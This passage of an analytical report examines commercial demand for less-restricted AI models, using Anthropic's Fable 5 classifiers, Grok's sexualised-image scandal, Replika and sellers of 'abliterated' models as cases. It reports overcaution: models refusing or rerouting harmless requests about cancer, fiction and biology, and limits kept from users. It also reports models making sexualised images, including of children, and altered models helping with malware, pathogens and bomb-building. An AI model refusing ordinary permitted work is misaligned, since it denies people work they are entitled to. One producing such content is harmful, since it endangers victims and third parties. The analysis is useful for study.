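Explaining a refusal does not always make it more acceptable, however. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 599 people each saw 18 replies, including correct answers, false answers and, in four of the five groups, refusals. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explanations made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but made no difference when they were frequent. Nor did refusals lead people to consider the system's other answers more accurate. A company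 that competes for satisfaction scores therefore has a reason to make its model answer more often, even where nobody has asked for anything edgy.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Many of the refusals people complain about probably protect nobody. Of the 2,655 ethical refusals that Pasch studied, 70% followed requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because the tool misses some harmful requests. Users penalized refusals of unflagged requests more heavily than refusals of flagged ones.

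The most prominent recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. When its filters, called classifiers, flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked about different types of cancer and how misinformation about the disease spreads online, and Claude quickly switched to Opus. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so customers who chose the more expensive model sometimes got answers from a cheaper one.

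Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocked despite knowing they were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at first it blocked almost all biology requests. Harmless and harmful work can look the same. For example, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

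Some of the anger was about secrecy. Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced AI models, and at launch it didn't tell users. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make these limits visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus.

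At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to close a reported cybersecurity loophole and warned that it would flag more harmless coding requests. In August, the company rewrote its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People could ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions, but the model still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more interventions than Opus 5.

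This is good evidence that paying professionals want fewer mistaken refusals, but weak evidence that they want an "uncensored" model, because a more accurate filter would satisfy most of the people asking about cancer. Even so, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up called Abliteration that removes refusals from an open-weight model and seems to be aiming at developers annoyed by Anthropic's safeguards. Some of those developers work in computer security, where a legitimate customer may need the same help a criminal would want, so it is difficult to separate their demand for fewer mistakes from demand for dangerous capabilities.

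### What Grok's subscribers thought they had bought

Complaints give some idea of what customers expected an edgy product to do. Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, obtained complaints about Grok from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, through a freedom of information request. The FTC had 873 that mentioned Grok and released 153. Many were about ordinary matters such as difficulty cancelling or limits on how much a subscriber could generate. The phrase "bait and switch" came up often.

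One Grok subscriber in Minnesota had decided that $30 a month was too expensive, but then accepted an offer of $10 a month for three months. A few weeks later, in May 2026, Grok began blocking nearly all of the subscriber's video requests, including repeats of requests that had worked before. The company's terms of service allow such changes, but the subscriber thought the product was no longer the one they had bought.

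A writer in New Jersey had a similar complaint about fiction. The writer said Grok had handled crime stories well since December, but by May it was refusing to write a kidnapping plot and lecturing about morality. Someone in Texas wanted "everything completely uncensored", including explicit deepfakes, while insisting that they never wanted to abuse anything. A model that still refused to make sexual images of real people could have satisfied the writer but not the Texan.

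Some users complained that Grok blocked too much, but others objected to content it didn't block. Some accused it of racial bias, and one alleged that it had produced disturbing images without being asked, including images of a child being harmed and of the user without clothes.

Novak could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. They also come only from people annoyed enough to write to a government agency. Even if all 873 came from different subscribers, that would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the 1.9 million people paying for Grok plans in March 2026. Most unhappy customers cancel without complaining, so this does not mean the rest were content. The complaints show what some buyers believed the promise covered, but they can't be used to estimate how many buyers believed it.

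### When Replika withdrew sexual role-play

Replika shows what can happen when a company takes away a less restricted product that people already use. The app, made by the American company Luka, gives each user an AI companion, and a paid plan of about $70 a year allowed romantic relationships with it. Around the start of 2023, Luka's social media adverts promoted suggestive selfies and erotic role-play. Some users liked these features a great deal, but others complained that their companion kept making unwanted sexual advances.

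In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, Luka blocked sexual role-play with its companions worldwide. Many users were distraught. They wrote that their companion had become cold or turned into someone else, and the moderators of Replika's forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

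Luka partly gave way in late March, letting people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion. It did not offer newer users the same choice. The decision was sensible because it helped keep existing customers without the risk of recruiting more on the same promise. It also suggests that losing a companion upset people at least as much as losing sex, since many of them asked for the old personality, which newcomers with no such attachment might not have missed.

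The episode is evidence that some people wanted the product strongly, but it gives little evidence of how many did. Luka said it had about 2 million users at the time, of whom 250,000 paid. One in eight is a high proportion for a chat app, but the paid plan also included extras such as voice calls, so not all subscribers were paying for erotica.

### Wanting, using and paying

Far more people may want a less restricted model than would use one regularly, and more may use one than would pay for it. The voting experiments measure only whether people want one. Someone who prefers an answer to a refusal has expressed a wish about one request, without paying anything, and may soon forget it. Kireyev's estimates for some of the newer models in his data suggest that a refusal often has very little effect on what people do next.

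Usage figures are harder to dismiss, because people spent time on the conversations. On OpenRouter, most conversations also cost money. But the customers in the sample had accepted less privacy in exchange for a discount, which suggests they care about price. A person who role-plays with a cheap open-weight model might stop if it cost $30 a month, as the subscriber in Minnesota nearly did. Professionals who run into over-refusals are probably the most willing to pay, since a blocked request wastes their working time, but they have little use for an edgy persona.

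Surveys of the general public tend to suggest that people don't want looser models. In a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pasch also cites earlier research by Kieslich and colleagues in which users generally supported safeguards against harmful content. But these questions are about rules for everyone, while a refusal affects a person's own request. Someone can want chatbots to refuse strangers who ask for fake nude pictures and still be irritated when a chatbot refuses to write a murder scene. Polls also include potential victims who aren't customers, whom usage statistics leave out.

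## What did the edgy positioning of Grok bring its maker?

In early 2025 xAI fit the worked example's description of a company that gains from looser safeguards. Grok was far less popular than ChatGPT, so xAI had few mainstream users to lose. Over the following year it relaxed Grok's limits on sexual material much further than its large rivals did, and the number of people using Grok rose sharply. Revenue grew far less, and it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the looser limits.

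### The push for more use in 2025

The fullest account of that year is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk and his companies did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there, and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Two people said he promoted a new measure in meeting after meeting called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. This target makes more sense for a company that also sells adverts and wants to look as if it is growing than for one that only charges a flat subscription. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said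 AI companies were loosening their image rules partly to show "that their user bases are really growing".

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion in a lace choker and a short black dress. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI had told the model to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be sexually forward. For other companions, xAI asked for "a magnetic, unforgettable connection" and suggested adding a question or a random story if the conversation stalled, a technique that could prolong a conversation on any subject. Ani combined sexual content with techniques for holding attention, but a company could sell either without the other.

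xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when labelling examples, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule, according to two people. One worker on the image generator said managers now allowed staff to label AI-made nudes, and another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. xAI had already asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that such work might cause "psychological stress", and it told recruiters to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material. Hiring and training people for this work takes far longer than rewriting a system prompt, so the change was clearly deliberate.

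For most of 2025, the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people. OpenAI had dozens in similar roles. The Information, a technology news site, later put xAI's safety team at about six in late 2025, according to a summary by Herald Business. The team may have grown, or the two figures may cover different jobs, but it was very small by either count. xAI also lost some staff over its push for users. Some engineers reportedly left after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, although the Post does not give their reasons.

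### The images of December and January

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could now tag Grok under a photograph, ask for a change and receive the result as a public reply. A worker on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X mostly found child abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known images, and a newly generated picture would not automatically match.

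On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The fourteenfold increase suggests that Musk's posts did a lot to spread the craze, though users had already started it in late December and it might have kept growing without him.

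There are two separate estimates of how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million images, or 41% of the total, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all the images Grok posted, this comes to about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

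The Center's broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would probably count, and the 3 million is not a count of victims or of illegal images. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age can be hard to judge in an altered image. Even 19,000 is a very large number for 11 days. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't contradict the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without showing nudity.

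On 8 January X restricted image requests to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images dropped significantly. Critics said the company was charging for abuse. The drop suggests that many of the people making these pictures were not paying customers and did not want to become them, though some may have stopped because of the outcry or to avoid attaching their payment details to such requests. About a week later X stopped Grok's public account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Users of Grok's own app and website could still make sexual content in private.

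### A surge in users

Grok attracted many new users during this time. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, found that the app's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days of December. Grok entered the top ten in Apple's ranking of free iPhone apps, after long being dozens of places below ChatGPT. Musk boasted that it was "hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another" and praised its up-to-the-second information.

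Traffic to Grok's website also grew. AIgazine, citing the web analytics firm Similarweb, reported that the number of new visitors rose by about 75% between December and January, and that they outnumbered returning visitors for the first time since March 2025. The site had 385.7 million visits in January, its highest monthly figure since at least February 2025.

X benefited as well, by its own account. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and a busy few days of news could also have raised engagement.

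Most of these figures measure how many people tried Grok. Someone who downloaded it out of curiosity and deleted it the next day raised the download count as much as someone who later subscribed.

### Did they stay?

Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) and PPC Land reported later Similarweb figures for the app and the website. SpaceX gave its own user count in the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

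| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Grok's features, including inside X (SpaceX) | 89 million (December 2025) | 117 million (March 2026) |
| Average daily users of the Grok app (Aaj News) | 13.9 million (March 2026) | 12.2 million (April 2026) |
| Rank among chatbot apps by daily users (Aaj News) | 2nd (January 2026) | 5th (April 2026) |
| Share of visits to the main AI chatbot websites (PPC Land) | 3.5% (mid-January 2026) | 2.8% (around May 2026) |

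SpaceX's figures show growth of 31% in three months, while Similarweb's show a decline, but both can be right. SpaceX counted anyone who used one of Grok's AI features at least once in a month, including people who used Grok only inside X. Similarweb's app figures count people who opened it on a given day, which is a much better sign of habit. SpaceX also gave no figures for January or February, so usage could have peaked in January and already been falling by March.

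Grok's 2.8% share was the same as a year earlier. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reported that total visits to generative AI websites had grown by 70% over the year. Grok's visits had therefore grown at roughly the same rate, but its gain in share was temporary.

Over a similar period, Google's Gemini rose from 7.3% to 26.7% of visits and Anthropic's Claude from 1.4% to nearly 8%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Neither company markets its model as edgy, and Anthropic would soon annoy customers with too many refusals. This is fairly strong evidence that a late entrant can take users from ChatGPT without loose safeguards. It is weaker evidence about what xAI should have done, because Google could promote Gemini through its own products and both companies had strong models.

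Grok had a larger share of the chatbot market in apps than in website visits, at least in January. Fortune (2026) cited data from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, that put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2% that month, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Its share of website visits in the same month was only about 3.5%. The gain in apps was large, even if much of it was later lost.

### How much of the use was sexual?

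On 25 June 2026, shortly after SpaceX's shares began trading, The Information reported that sexual uses, including pornographic images and videos and adult role-play, made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. It attributed the estimate to "two recent xAI employees" (quoted in Gruber, 2026), whom Herald Business describes as former employees. Users also sent pornographic requests to Grok's coding model, reportedly because it was cheaper.

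The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from two former employees, who may have a grievance. But it fits what other people at xAI told the Post, and the most popular posts on forums for Grok users were often pornographic. The meaning of "traffic" is also unclear. If it means requests, a small minority of heavy users could account for most of it.

The public images on X were a tiny part of what Grok produced. SpaceX said in its prospectus, according to Herald Business, that xAI's models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 330 million images a day. At the height of the craze, Grok's account on X posted about half a million a day. xAI could therefore stop the public images, which caused most of the outrage, and lose very little usage, but it risked losing much more if it restricted what people made in private.

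SpaceX boasted about its video tools before the listing without saying how much of the demand was for pornography, according to The Information. Investors also could not tell from SpaceX's warning about Grok's looser modes how much use Grok might lose if regulators or app stores forced it to be stricter.

### What it earned

SpaceX doesn't publish Grok's revenue. The filing gives no separate figure for Grok subscriptions or for sales of access to developers, according to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney. The closest published figure combines X and Grok subscriptions, which brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024, according to Social Media Today. The AI division's total revenue, which includes X, rose by about $580 million that year, from $2.62 billion to $3.2 billion (Digital Applied, 2026). These combined subscriptions therefore accounted for more than 60% of the growth.

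The $365 million increase supports the view that Grok helped the business, but it includes money from people who paid for X without caring about Grok, and about 70% of subscribers in March 2026 were on X plans. Even if the edgy positioning had caused the entire increase, that would be about 11% of the division's revenue for the year.

If each of the 1.9 million people on Grok's own plans paid $30 a month, they would bring in $57 million a month, or $684 million a year. The true figure could be higher or lower, because xAI also sells cheaper and more expensive plans and offers discounts.

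The first quarter of 2026 is the clearest test because it included the record downloads. The AI division took in $818 million, compared with an average of $800 million a quarter in 2025. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* noted that this was about a third less than Twitter alone had earned in the quarter before Musk bought it. The surge in users had hardly any visible effect on the division's total revenue. The usual drop in advertising after Christmas may have offset new subscription revenue, and some new users may have subscribed later, but a large and immediate gain would probably have shown up.

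The division's operating loss that quarter was $2.5 billion, up from $0.9 billion a year earlier. SpaceX attributes the division's losses to its early stage and continued investment, and it spent $7.7 billion on the division's buildings and equipment in those three months. A more cautious Grok would also have needed expensive data centres, so it would be wrong to blame the loss on the edgy positioning. Generating two billion videos a month must have used a great deal of computing power, but SpaceX has not published the figures needed to work out whether the loosely restricted product earned more than it cost to run.

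### Results since the listing

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share. Its AI division's revenue nearly tripled from $2.56 billion in the second quarter (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026) to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). By then SpaceX had renamed the division "Super Intelligence".

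Most of this growth seems to have little to do with Grok's character. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) describes the division as building data centres and renting out their computing power. In August managers said they expected these cloud services to remain the largest source of growth in the near term (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*). Customers include Google and Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, about 22 times what Grok's subscribers would bring in at $30 each. If it paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of the division's revenue.

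Subscriptions grew. ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* attributes the second quarter's increase to cloud agreements and to Grok and X subscriptions, but doesn't break down how much each contributed.

The rental business also makes heavy users more expensive to keep. If Anthropic and Google will pay for spare computing power, a computer that makes pornographic videos for a free user or a flat-fee subscriber is one SpaceX could have rented out. SpaceX loses that rent even if the cost of running the machines stays the same.

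### The Paris prosecutors' suspicion

Before the listing, prosecutors in Paris said someone may have deliberately created the controversy "to artificially boost the value of companies X and X AI" ahead of the planned share sale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. They passed this suspicion to the US Department of Justice and contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They were already investigating X over the images and other matters.

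The prosecutors had not proved this suspicion. X's lawyer in France was not immediately available for comment. Musk had called an earlier summons and a search of X's French offices a "political attack".

The evidence for this is mostly Musk's behaviour. Le Monde reported that prosecutors interpreted several of his posts at the height of the controversy as encouragement to make nonconsensual images. He also publicised Grok's rising usage while the criticism was growing. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, less than a month after the peak. Its prospectus later compared Grok's users in March with those in December, so the growth it showed investors included the surge.

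None of this shows that Musk planned the controversy to raise the price. He had joked about sex in his companies' marketing for years, and it is normal for a chief executive to boast about rising usage. A scandal was also a risky way to impress investors. This one led to investigations in several countries, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, published for European buyers, lists regulation of its AI products and X among the company's main risks.

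SpaceX's share price is also almost no help in valuing Grok's reputation, because investors were buying rockets, satellite internet and plans for data centres in space as well. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*, reported that SpaceX was valued at $2 trillion at its listing and had lost close to $500 billion from its peak by early August. The shares then fell 14% after the first results, which Patra and Kapadia attributed to heavy spending on AI infrastructure.

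### Other explanations for the growth

Grok's growth started before the scandal. Direct visits to its website rose from about 200 million in October 2025 to more than 310 million in January, according to AIgazine. Some of the 72% rise in downloads was therefore probably a continuation of this growth rather than a result of the images.

New models are one possible cause. Musk was promoting a new version of Grok in January, and people may have come for better answers. Another is xAI's prominence inside X, which had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. Adding a Grok feature to X could raise the number of people who used Grok even if the feature were inoffensive. The image editor was new, free and easy to use, so some people would have tried it for harmless edits.

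The effects of the scandal and the loose safeguards are also hard to separate. Some people probably downloaded Grok because they wanted to make sexual images, and others because it was in the news. The first group might stay as long as xAI allowed such images, while the second would lose interest quickly. The fall in app use in the spring could mean that the curious had left. But xAI had tightened some of its rules in January, so it could equally mean that people who wanted the looser product had left. These explanations have opposite implications for the business, because the second suggests that loose safeguards had kept people using Grok.

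The new rules could in principle help to tell them apart. X said in January that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal. SpaceX could compare how many users it kept in countries with and without the block, before and after the change. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the company's prospectus does not give user numbers by country. The comparison would also be imperfect, because people who could no longer make such images on X might have downloaded the Grok app to make them there.

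There is better evidence on rude humour, which did not make Grok a leading app. xAI had offered it since 2023 and later opened Grok to people outside X's most expensive plan, but the app still ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app stores until the image craze. Ani had no obvious effect on website traffic, which was fairly quiet in the summer of 2025, although these figures would not include anyone who talked to Ani in the app.

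## Who sells models with the safeguards removed, and on what argument?

xAI trains its own models, but most firms that sell "uncensored" AI start from a model that someone else has given away. A laboratory such as Meta, Google or China's Alibaba publishes an open-weight model, usually after training it to refuse harmful requests. Other people alter it so that it refuses less, and post their version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Services then run the altered version on their own computers and charge customers to use it. Removing a model's refusals has become cheap and no longer takes much expertise, so the original laboratory bears most of the cost of developing the product.

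Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, traced the supply chain of models with the safeguards removed for 10a Labs, an AI security company. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face published such models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. A largely separate set of accounts compresses these models to run on home computers, and three of those accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Each altered model has 2.4 compressed copies on average, so deleting the original does little to stop people getting it. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but copies of its models still circulate.

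Dolphin, a family of altered models that Eric Hartford began releasing in 2023, started as a hobbyist project and became part of this trade. Much of its popularity comes from convenience, since developers can install it with a single command through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models, and 499 of them relied on Dolphin. The company Venice AI later paid Hartford to make a new Dolphin model, which anyone could download. Volunteers soon made 73 copies of it.

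### Venice AI

Venice is the most commercially developed seller that Garcia and colleagues identified. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded it with Jesse Proudman in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). The company offers more than 200 models, including uncensored ones and mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

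In July 2026 Venice raised $65 million, its first outside investment, The Block reported in *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). The company said it had reached 3 million users in April and made a profit in the first quarter. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was reportedly above $70 million. That is about $23 per user, close to the $20 in the worked example, though the user count may include people who signed up and rarely came back.

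Voorhees valued Venice at $1 billion, but the investors received 8.98% of the shares for their $65 million, which implies a value of about $724 million. They also got 1.5 million of the company's own cryptocurrency tokens and the right to buy 5 million more. The token's price had risen more than 700% that year, so some investors may have been betting on the token as much as on demand for AI with fewer refusals.

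Developers can use Venice's uncensored models cheaply. Garcia and colleagues list a price of 20 cents per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and 50 cents for one made for role-play. At the role-play model's price, a 50-exchange conversation of 255,000 tokens would cost roughly 13 cents, depending on the charge for output. Because Venice charges developers by use rather than a flat fee, heavy users pay more than light ones.

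### Abliteration

Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, focuses on professional customers. On 31 August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose licence allows commercial reuse. Abliteration runs its version itself and sells access to it, but does not let customers download it (*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It*, 2026).

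Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson told Wright that its models would not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that TechCrunch found the service still granted requests for password-stealing code and for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Abliteration is therefore selling help with dangerous tasks, which Grok's marketing mostly avoided.

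Abliteration's customers can add their own rules through its Policy Gateway. According to the company's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the gateway can allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate a request, or remove private details from it. A bank could use it to let its security team simulate attacks while blocking the same requests from other staff. The gateway is optional, so a criminal can leave it off.

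The visible text on Abliteration's website is aimed at security teams, researchers and defence contractors. The keywords in the site's code, which help describe it to search engines, also include "unfiltered ai chat" and "claude refused prompt alternative". Abliteration evidently hopes to attract people whose requests have just been refused elsewhere, whatever they were asking for.

Abliteration also promises on its website that the original model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such promises. It examined 21,600 decisions under uncertainty by models from several families and found that removing refusals also changed how the models decided. The study did not test Abliteration's product, but a customer who needs reliable judgement should test an altered model before assuming it works like the original.

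### Smaller sellers and price competition

Many other sellers are much smaller. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 AI applications listed in online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. One of them, the companion service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If 14,000 users paid that price, it would take in about $3.4 million a year, less than a twentieth of Venice's annualised revenue.

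Several companies now sell nominally the same product. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a service that sends each request to one of several hosts of altered GLM and DeepSeek models and lets customers compare their prices. A seller can't charge much for the lack of refusals, since customers can go to another host or download an altered model for free. It has to make money from something else, such as fast computers, privacy or tools for business customers. In the worked example, the entrant profited from looser safeguards largely because it had no competitors, but this part of the market now has several.

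### Counting uncensored models

Researchers disagree about how many of these models exist, mostly because they count different things. Lin and colleagues used links between models and their training data to find any model without proper safeguards. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counts repositories (the pages from which people download a model) for models modified to weaken their safety training. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) and Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) give the number of models labelled "abliterated", a common term for those altered to remove refusals.

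| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | Models without proper safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, October 2025 | Repositories of safety-modified models | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues, January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues, same period | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| WYSU, May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
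| Guézennec, September 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | 8,159 |

The clearest trend is in the number of models labelled "abliterated", which grew more than tenfold in about two years, from about 600 in 2024. Garcia and colleagues also found that people published about 89 altered models a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase is partly because the work has become easier, so it does not mean that demand nearly quadrupled.

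Download figures are better evidence of demand, but they are easy to misread. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, and one, Mistral-7B, with more than 19 million. Mistral-7B is a base model that its developer released without moderation, and people download it for all kinds of projects, so its downloads can't all be counted as demand for an uncensored chatbot. One person may also download a model many times, and a website may serve thousands of users from a single download.

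Models labeled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, according to Garcia and colleagues' summary. The Dolphin model that Venice commissioned reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time, but Venice's test used different requests, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Of the applications on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and another 16% processed documents. Only 92, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or stories, which seems low given how much role-play OpenRouter recorded. But the GitHub data count projects that programmers build, not how often people use them, and one popular companion service could have more users than hundreds of hobby projects. Garcia and colleagues classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their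 makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. This is a rough estimate, because they used an AI model to sort the projects and did not check its work against human judgements.

### Autonomy and distrust of large firms

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool for removing refusals from AI models, compares AI to a search engine. He told a reporter, in a story WYSU carried, that criminals use AI models because they are "tools". On this view, an adult who can buy a violent novel or a chemistry textbook without explaining why should be equally free to ask software questions on their own computer.

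This argument is persuasive for requests that affect only the person asking, such as erotica about invented characters. It is much less persuasive for requests that could hurt someone else, because a user cannot accept risks on other people's behalf. The comparison with a search engine is also incomplete, because a model can encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, described altered models that cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb. He worried most about the effect of such encouragement on people with no other social contact.

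Weidmann also objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. If only powerful people have unrestricted models, he argues, they will keep their power forever. This is probably the sellers' best political argument. When a few companies handle much of the world's writing and research, an overcautious rule at one of them can make a lawful subject harder to discuss for millions of people, who can't vote on the rule and often can't appeal it.

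The problem he describes is real, but solving it does not require a model with no refusals. Governments or customers could press large developers to publish their rules, explain refusals and correct mistakes. People could also choose among open-weight models with different rules. Someone may reasonably distrust OpenAI's judgement about politics or sex and still want every company to refuse to help with a biological weapon.

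### Security research and access checks

Security workers have a practical need for models that refuse less. To test whether criminals can trick a bank's AI agent into moving money, for example, a tester has to imitate the criminals. Abliteration says testing such agents is among the first areas where it has seen strong demand. Its co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders need to model attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models*. Teams that build abuse filters also need examples of abuse, which mainstream models may refuse to write.

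The same service is useful to attackers. Abliteration launched its cheaper model on 23 October 2026, the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. The company presented the model as affordable for defenders. But the lower price also helps anyone looking for unrepaired websites, and an attacker needs to find only one, while defenders have to repair them all.

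A seller could separate some of these customers by asking testers to show who employs them or to prove that they control the website they want to attack. Abliteration doesn't require standard identity checks, which it considers a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and it warns that they could shut out smaller providers. It has a point, since a name doesn't reveal a motive and an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. But checks would still discourage people who fear being traced, and would give investigators somewhere to start after an attack.

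A determined criminal could avoid any check by downloading an altered model, so the benefit of checks depends on what the seller adds. About 41% of the models that Garcia and colleagues counted have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many home computers. The most capable open-weight models usually need much more expensive machines, so a company that hosts one gives its customers something that most could not run at home. This is a good reason to concentrate checks on hosts of powerful models, and it supports the proposal in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* to extend legal obligations to hosting services.

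In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and gave it a series of ethically dubious requests, and it did not refuse in any test, Wright reported. Anthropic concluded that governments and others were likely to use such models to cause harm. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but TechCrunch's results with Abliteration's service are consistent with it.

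### Fiction and state censorship

Fiction writers need to portray murderers, bigots and abusers, and the New Jersey writer whose kidnapping plot Grok refused is a typical potential customer. A mainstream developer could meet most of this demand by allowing dark themes in stories while still refusing usable instructions for a crime. Some cases would still be difficult because a user can disguise a real request as a scene in a novel. Not all fiction is harmless, either. Lin and colleagues found that some erotic role-play on uncensored models involved children, material that even Abliteration says it blocks.

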